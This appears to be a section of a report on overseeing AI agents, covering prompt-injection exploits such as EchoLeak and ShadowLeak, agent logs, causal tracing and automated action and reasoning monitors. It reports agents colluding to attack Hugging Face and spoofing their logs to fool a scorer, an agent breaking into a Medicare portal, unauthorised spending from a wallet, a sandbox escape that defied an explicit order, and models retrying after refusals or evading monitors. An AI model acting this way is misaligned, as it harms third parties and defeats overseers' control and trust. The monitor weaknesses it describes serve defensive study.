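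Developers might be able to train agents to be more forthcoming. If only 1% of hijacked runs produced a clean report, such a report would be strong evidence that the run was not hijacked, as the first row shows. A bookkeeper could also ask a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant paid anyone who had not sent an invoice. Lee and colleagues did not test longer conversations, and they acknowledge that users might notice an attack later in one. But the same model would answer the follow-up question from the same context window, and even a fully honest report would come after the transfers had gone through.

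### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, leak confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists Microsoft's own severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's lower rating of 7.5.

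An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack took effect when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and its search for relevant material brought up the email. The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports instead that Copilot scanned emails in the background, which suggests that even the question was unnecessary. The first version is more likely to be right because it matches the technical account by Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the flaw, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

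Anything in Copilot's context window could leave the organisation. Ravia lists the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could fetch material from the employee's mailbox, stored documents and Teams chats, so the window might contain a contract, a salary or a password.

The employee saw an answer to the question. According to Reddy and Gujral, the only visible trace would have looked like a broken link or image. Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, but the planted text got it to leave out the attacker's email. The model writes these citations itself, so they can omit things, like any other part of its report.

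In the Arena, the final answer hid a harmful action that had already happened. In EchoLeak, the answer was also the means of attack, because the employee's own software leaked the data when it displayed the answer. In both cases, a user who read every answer carefully before acting on it would have been too late to prevent the harm.

There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak, and the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who found it. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers, and Ravia knew of no victims. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit only in the sense that the attack worked on a commercial product.

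That is reassuring, but Microsoft did not specify in its statement to Goldman whether it had searched its own records or had only received no reports of a leak. A lack of reports would not be reassuring, because an employee who had seen a normal answer, and perhaps a broken image, would have had nothing to complain about.

Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a test by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg in which an agent read a web page with hidden text, looked up a secret in a company's internal files and sent it to an outside server. The user had asked only for a routine search and saw no sign that the agent had done anything else. The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model. Some models resisted nearly all of them, while others consistently followed the hidden instructions.

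Another flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect sensitive information from the inbox and send it to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and its discovery did not reveal any victims. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the data would have left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so the user's browser and the security software on a company's own computers might have recorded nothing. A company that suspected a leak might have had to ask OpenAI what the agent had done.

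## Logs: what a record of an agent's run can show

A company that suspects a leak need not rely on the agent's own account if it has a log, the stored record of a run. The harness can record the inputs, tool calls, results and approvals in order as the run proceeds. Hidden instructions and incomplete reports would matter much less if every run had a good log and somebody read it in time. However, logs give an overseer only part of the missing information, which is the first half of premise 4.

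### A log of the invoice run

Suppose the fraudster uses the imitation email, with a supplier's false bank details inside message 17. A useful log would begin by identifying the agent ("office-assistant-03, acting for the bookkeeper") and the exact version of the model. Some of its entries might look like this:

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Task | "Read this week's messages and pay the invoices that are due" | Bookkeeper, signed in |
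| 36 | 09:01:15 | Tool call | Open message 17 | Model |
| 37 | 09:01:16 | Tool result | Full text of message 17, as the model received it | Mail server, which gives an unknown outside address as the sender |
| 114 | 09:04:10 | Tool call | Pay £1,940 to the account ending 4471 for invoice 2208 | Model |
| 115 | 09:04:10 | Approval | None requested | Harness settings |
| 116 | 09:04:11 | Tool result | Payment accepted | Payment service |
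| 123 | 09:04:40 | Final answer | "I have paid the five invoices due this week" | Model |

Each field answers a different question:

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Agent and principal | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| Model version | Which model would an investigator have to test? |
| Time | What had the agent already read when it acted? |
| Exact input | What text did the model work from? |
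| Source | Where did the text come from, according to a system its writer does not control? |
| Arguments of the tool call | How much money, and to which account? |
| Result | Did the action go through? |
| Approval | Did a person allow it, and what did that person see? |

The assistant mistook message 17 for two emails. The log records it as one email from one sender, because the mail server filled in the sender field. A colleague who searched the log for the account ending in 4471 would see that it first appears in entry 37, under a stranger's address, and could probably work out the fraud in a few minutes.

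This depends on the log containing the text the model received. A link to a web page is a poor substitute, because a colleague who follows it may see a different page. The log should also record the source of any notes from earlier sessions. If the assistant saved the false bank details in March and used them in April, the April log should identify the March run that produced the note. Otherwise, a colleague can't trace the details back past the note.

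### Standards for agent logs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and companies already use it to find faults in websites and databases. It represents a job as a set of nested, timed steps. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for the steps of an agent's run, such as a call to a model or a tool, and for details such as the model's name and the agent's identifier. A firm that uses agents from several vendors can then examine all their logs with the same software.

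The most revealing fields, which hold prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results, are optional. The conventions leave them out by default because they can be long and may contain private data. Under these defaults, entry 114 would show that the assistant called the payment tool at 09:04:10, but not the amount or the account. Even with full content, the standard labels identify message 17 only as the output of a tool, so somebody has to add the sender's address as a separate field.

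An agent identifier is most useful if other services record it as well. If the assistant signs in to the bank with the bookkeeper's credentials, the bank's records will attribute all five payments to the bookkeeper. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. NIST asked for public comment on how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation, but the paper did not give firms a standard to follow.

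### Tamper-evident storage

A log is weak evidence if the person or program under suspicion can edit it. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also covers the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

If someone alters the account number in entry 114, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm also needs to regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

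The chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true. This weakness became important in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

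OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible, from the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. They wrongly believed it would check their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their runs, for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records.

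Some agents succeeded in falsifying their logs on a small scale. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain a tool call that the agent had "spoofed", so that the log shows one command but a different one ran. In one case the logged command should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". All the spoofing Wijk and colleagues found was this obvious, though they could not rule out subtler cases.

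A hash chain would have preserved these false entries. The record is better protected if something outside the agent's control writes it. Some agents could edit log files in their own working environment but correctly concluded that those files were not the authoritative copy. In the invoice run, the firm's bank statement is such an independent record, because the assistant may be able to make payments but cannot rewrite the statement afterwards.

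### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Despite the spoofing, Wijk and colleagues could explain most of what happened from the stored records, which included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, along with transcripts of their actions and reasoning. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers established how the attack began, which agents coordinated it and why others joined, details that the agents' final answers could hardly have provided.

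The gaps in the record show why the fields in the sample log matter. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering those would take too much time and computing, so the investigators had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. For much of the investigation, they also thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, when it was an important coordinating agent's name for itself.

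To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity, but that these transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the activity because many had small parts missing. That is good coverage by most standards, but it would still be a problem if the missing part contained the decisive message.

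There was too much text for a person to read, with many transcripts running to several million tokens. If the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, one person reading at the pace assumed for the invoice run would need around 35 years of full-time work to read them all. Kolt worries that monitoring may not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. This was an example, even though the attack was over and nobody had to react in real time.

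Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents read most of the transcripts. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent summarised an attempt to plant malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators still think, probably rightly, that they could not have done the work in the time available without this help.

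### Which input caused the action?

The log of the invoice run shows that the assistant read message 17 and later paid the account ending 4471. The message almost certainly caused the payment, because the account number appears in no other input. The order of events alone would not prove this, and many actions include no such identifying detail. If the assistant sends a customer list to an outsider and three messages mention that list, the log does not show which of them caused it to do so.

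An investigator can test each suspect by repeating the step without it. Write *x* for the full input, *x*₋ᵢ for the same input with passage *i* removed, and *a* for the action. The influence of the passage is then

$$\Delta_i=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid x_{-i})$$

A large value means the action becomes much less likely without the passage. Testing every message and web page in the invoice run would take 52 repetitions of the payment step, which is practical for one suspicious payment.

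The test can miss the messages responsible. If the fraudster puts the same false bank details in messages 17 and 31, removing only one doesn't change the outcome, because the other is enough to produce it, so both score close to zero. Testing all pairs would catch this case, but it requires 1,326 more repetitions and would fail if the fraudster sent a third copy.

Causal tracing can also point to an innocent passage. The payment would not have happened without the supplier's genuine invoice, so that invoice also gets a high score. An investigator still has to decide which of the high-scoring passages the agent should have ignored.

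In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University published TracLLM, a faster method that scores groups of passages, keeps the most influential groups and divides them until it reaches single passages. It can still take hundreds of seconds to trace one output. AttnTrace, a later method from the same university, is quicker. It uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that reflect how strongly the model draws on each part of the input, but customers of closed commercial models cannot see them. Attackers may also learn to evade such methods, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON, which relied on a similar rerun.

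Any method that repeats the run requires access to the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. A firm could have the same problem if its vendor had retired the model version that made a disputed payment.

Recorded reasoning is evidence that is easier to collect. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June 2026 and spent money from it without permission. The model's recorded reasoning includes the question of whether this was allowed and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned", which is unusually direct evidence of why an agent did something. But a model's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced it, and an assistant fooled by the imitation email would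 write only that a supplier had changed banks.

### Missing records and private data

A firm that rents an assistant gets only the log the vendor offers. The exact inputs may exist only on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may withhold the model's reasoning. Even Wijk and colleagues, working inside OpenAI's offices, had no direct access to the company's systems. They had to request data and accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction, and OpenAI was generous with additional material.

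The firm can keep its own record by routing tool calls through a server it controls. This server would record every payment request and every message the assistant opened, regardless of what the vendor logged. It would miss anything the assistant did with tools that run on the vendor's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT.

A complete log also creates security and legal risks. The log of the invoice run contains the full text of 40 emails, which might include a customer's bank details or a colleague's medical certificate. Anyone who stole the log could read those emails without access to the mailbox. European data protection law requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

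One compromise is to store fingerprints of the inputs instead of the text. If a copy of message 17 turns up later, the fingerprint can confirm that the assistant read exactly that message. But if the fraudster has changed the web page and nobody kept a copy, nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint. A plain fingerprint also gives little protection to short items such as an eight-digit account number, because a computer can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds.

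Another compromise is to delete full inputs after a short time and keep only the outline of the run. How long to keep the inputs depends on how long problems take to surface, which is often more than a month. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the evidence of its earliest incident, in April, before it reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister later released to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it read parts of the internal program files, obtained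 a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

This was on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

| Stage | Length |
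|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery at OpenAI | 54 days |
| From discovery to the email | 30 days |
| From the email until someone at the agency saw it | About 36 hours |

The first two stages add up to 84 days, the figure given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) and elsewhere. That count mixes an American date with an Australian one, and the actual time was just under 83 days.

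OpenAI found the breach in its own records. Bot Mutiny reports the company's explanation that it was reviewing earlier tests and training because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence existed from the start, but without that attack the breach might have remained unknown for much longer. The Australian government had not noticed it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why.

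ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Missing records did not cause this delay. Some checking was reasonable, but the portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI investigated, and the company has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

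The log still let OpenAI tell the agency how the agent had got in and what it appeared to have taken, and the agency's staff confirmed the weakness within days of seeing the email. But the log could not prevent the breach, and for 54 days it did not help anyone respond.

Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of them from May or June, and says the company did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. OpenAI did not find the 26 June cryptocurrency payment until September, although the record showed the model questioning whether it had permission.

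Staff can also read the record early and still respond too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since extended automated monitoring of runs as they happen to all its tests and reinforcement learning, though whether such monitoring would do better is a separate question.

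Neither case is known to involve prompt injection. The Medicare agent seems to have broken in to complete its research, and no outsider is known to have planted text for it. The Hugging Face case is closer to prompt injection, because the agents received requests and assignments from other agents and, as Wijk and colleagues point out, may have taken them for instructions. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. But these messages came from agents working on the same benchmark, and no outside attacker was trying to take control of them.

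The cases are therefore evidence about how quickly companies read their logs, and only indirectly about hijacked agents. A hijack might take longer to discover. OpenAI has specialist staff and could search for attempts to break into computers, which tend to look suspicious in a transcript, whereas the payment in entry 114 looks like all the other payments.

### Duties to keep logs in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A firm whose assistant runs entirely on a vendor's servers may therefore have few logs to keep.

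An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The duties would cover an agent that screens job applications, which is useful because some applicants hide instructions in theirs. They probably would not cover an assistant that pays invoices.

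The six-month minimum would have been long enough to preserve the evidence in the Medicare case. But the Act would probably not have applied to that agent even in Europe, because it largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market. The Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. A provider could therefore plausibly comply without storing the full text of every page an agent reads.

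The Act requires deployers to monitor their high-risk systems and providers to analyse data on how theirs perform, but it sets no deadline for reading the log after a run. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so the time that evidence spends unread in a log does not count towards the limit.

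## Automated monitors: what a second system can catch

A monitor is a program that examines an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions and can raise an alarm or block an action. Unlike a log, which can go unread for months, a monitor can check a run while the agent is still working. The second half of premise 4 is that monitors, like logs, give an overseer only part of the missing information.

Monitors differ in what they examine. An input screen examines incoming text, such as messages and web pages. An action classifier examines a tool call before the harness runs it. A reasoning monitor examines the chain of thought, the text many models write to work through a problem before acting. In the invoice run, these monitors would examine message 17, the request to pay £1,940, and whatever the assistant wrote to itself in between.

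### Screening what the agent reads

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, includes an input screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans everything the agent's tools return, including files, web pages and command output. If a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning that the agent should treat it with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.

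False alarms do less harm when a monitor warns the agent about a page instead of blocking it. Harmless pages, such as tutorials on prompt injection, often contain suspicious phrases. A programmer whose agent can't open those pages would soon disable the monitoring, whereas an agent that has received a warning can still read them. However, a warning also lets a real attack reach the model.

Anthropic gives no error rate for its probe, and the filters that Nasr et al. and Choi et al. tested performed poorly. The probe may be better, but any input screen has to classify a message before the agent acts, mostly from the wording. A message that gives a supplier's new bank details in ordinary business English contains nothing for the screen to detect.

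### Checking what the agent is about to do

Auto mode also has an action classifier, which replaces the person who would otherwise approve each step. Some tool calls bypass it, including file searches and edits inside the user's project folder, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier.

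It works in two stages. First, a language model produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point. If the model flags an action, it examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
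|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

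Later results are somewhat better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%), far more than human reviewers did in the same study. That rate may not hold for less obvious dangers, since a transfer to a fraudster may look like any other payment.

A test by outsiders had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The researchers varied how specific each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions they classed as dangerous and blocked 20% of the rest. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that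 did reach it. Another language model did much of the labelling, with some human checks, and the scenarios were a stress test, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result fits a warning in Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier knows too little about the environment.

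None of these tests measured how well the classifier catches hijacked agents. Anthropic tuned it for two other problems, agents that do more than the user wanted and agents that make honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. Anthropic argues that the same defence works against prompt injection, since a dangerous action is dangerous whatever prompted it. This argument is convincing for an agent that tries to upload its user's passwords, but less convincing for one that pays an invoice to the wrong account.

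### The monitor's dilemma

Suppose an action classifier had to judge the office assistant's payment of £1,940 to the account ending 4471. If the classifier reads message 17, the fraudster can tailor the imitation email to both the classifier and the assistant, and it may fool them both. If the classifier doesn't read message 17, it has no evidence that the account belongs to a fraudster.

Anthropic designed its classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or anything the agent wrote about its reasons. Excluding the tool results keeps out most text planted by strangers, and excluding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something similar.

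In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still catch the transfer because the user did not ask the agent to send secrets anywhere.

Anthropic acknowledges that under this design, if an agent cancels a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the identifier up or invented it. The same problem affects all five payments in the invoice run, because the bookkeeper did not type any of the account numbers. The classifier could block or allow all five, but it could not pick out the fraudulent one. By the informativeness principle, its verdict on that payment is uninformative, since a genuine payment would look the same.

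Google made a similar choice for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vets each action the agent proposes without seeing untrusted web content. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the critic receives only metadata about the action, so it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". Web content can still influence the critic indirectly, because the agent that proposes the action has read the page.

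Giving the monitor more to read doesn't always help, even without an attacker. When Anthropic included tool results and the agent's messages, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's wishes. Anthropic attributes this to longer transcripts being harder to read and containing more of the agent's own framing. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

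One partial remedy is to give the monitor facts that the attacker did not write. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

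The equivalent for the office assistant would be the firm's supplier list. A classifier with access to the list could flag the account ending 4471 without reading any email, though it would also flag new accounts when suppliers had genuinely changed banks.

Subagents make it harder for the classifier to know whose words to trust. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. It runs the classifier again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this second check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the subagent's results, with a warning attached.

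### Testing the layers together

An attacker has to get text past the input screen and then make the agent propose an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic says getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. This is probably right for ordinary prompt injection. Using both checks doesn't help much against a false record, because the record contains no instruction for the screen to find and leads to an action that fits the user's request. In tests by Choi and colleagues, neither kind of check stopped many false records.

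Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions in 72 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison describes Anthropic's statements about this result as "big claims".

The test does not show that the monitors were responsible. Without any safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode.

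The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more about what a monitor can add, because many more attacks succeeded against it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI Codex's own action reviewer. Most of Codex's actions run inside a sandbox (a restricted environment), and the reviewer, a separate agent, approves or denies those that cross its boundary. It approves about 99% of the actions it examines, and Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

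In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly 70%. An attacker who kept trying would still have a good chance of succeeding. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### False alarms when hijacks are rare

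Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions, of which one is the work of a hijacked agent. It detects 89% of hijacked actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. On average it will produce 100 false alarms and 0.89 real ones. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of actions that are hijacked, the number of false alarms for each real one is

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}=\frac{0.01\times 0.9999}{0.89\times 0.0001}\approx 112$$

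Better detection would barely change this. Even a monitor that caught every hijack would raise 100 false alarms for each real one, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 honest actions. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps in direct proportion, which is the reason for auto mode's second stage:

| Monitor | Hijacks detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 actions | Chance that an alarm is real |
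|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 89% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 113 |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 98.2% | 8.5% | 850 | 1 in 866 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 94.3% | 0.4% | 40 | 1 in 43 |

The auto mode rows use the detection rates for artificial data leaks, which may be too high for subtler hijacks. The rate of one hijacked action in 10,000 is also an assumption. If the true rate is one in a million, each ratio is about 100 times worse.

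OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's or company's wishes. Level 4 has only ever been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests, but OpenAI still has good reason to keep it because a real case could occur.

### What happens after an alarm

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the harness responds. If every alarm ended the run and the monitor checked all 58 tool calls in the invoice run, a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 44% of honest runs, and a 0.4% rate would stop 21%. If the monitor checked only the five payments, a 0.4% rate would stop about 2%. The share of honest runs stopped therefore depends heavily on which actions the monitor checks.

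The harness could ask the bookkeeper instead. At 58 calls a week, the agent would take more than three years to reach 10,000 actions, and the 100 false alarms would average about one every 12 days. The bookkeeper could tolerate that, but a programmer whose agent makes thousands of tool calls a day would get dozens of questions daily. The questions would also be useful only if people answered them carefully.

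Auto mode refuses the action and lets the agent continue. It returns the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually needs only one retry. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include at least one refusal.

Retrying also gives a hijacked agent more chances to get an action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 11% of hijacked actions at random, an agent that tried three times would get at least one through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). The figure is probably lower for identical attempts, because the classifier is likely to give the same result each time. Auto mode limits the danger by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asking a person to decide. If nobody is available, as in an automated pipeline,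 the run ends.

This arrangement relies partly on the agent's good faith. OpenAI tested how models behave just after Auto-review has refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar. GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither model was under an attacker's influence, and a hijacked agent might be more persistent.

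### Reading the agent's reasoning

The same action can be an honest mistake, the result of an attack or deliberate misconduct, and the chain of thought may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A model that does badly in a test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and its answers alone may not show which. If an assistant wrote "message 17 instructs me to make a transfer, so I will do that first" in its chain of thought, a monitor could tell that the assistant had been hijacked and by which message.

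OpenAI therefore wants monitors to read the same text that Anthropic withholds from its action classifier. Anthropic describes the two methods as complementary, because a classifier can catch a bad action even when the reasoning behind it looks innocent, and a reasoning monitor can catch bad intentions that the action doesn't reveal.

To measure how informative the reasoning is, OpenAI gives a second model part of the record of a task and asks it a question about what the first model did. The monitor may receive only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

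$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that received only actions, and they generally did better the longer the reasoning was.

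OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. Longer reasoning closes much of the gap, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a change testers made to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that change. This is worrying because a prompt injection is also a change to the input, made by an outsider.

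Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the actions. Astra's actions are somewhat easier to judge than GPT-5.6 Sol's, since monitors that received only actions scored higher on Astra. But monitors that received everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. The company stresses that its findings come largely from such tests and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The comparison with the predecessor is a fair reason for reassurance, but the point about instructed tests is less convincing because Astra's reasoning was also shorter and less informative in tests where nobody had asked it to hide anything.

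OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it does not specify, without new ways to show that its models behave well. Competitors may be less cautious. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers Astra's reported use of looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning, which is one of the changes OpenAI found.

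Even very candid reasoning would help little against data injection, because the agent treats the false record as true. The bookkeeper's firm may also be unable to run a reasoning monitor itself, since OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning from customers.

### Monitoring whole runs

Most action classifiers judge one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's public instructions were to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants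 had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

The instructions were written for anyone who entered the benchmark, not as an attack. But the model prioritized a stranger's text over its principal's explicit order, as happens in a prompt injection.

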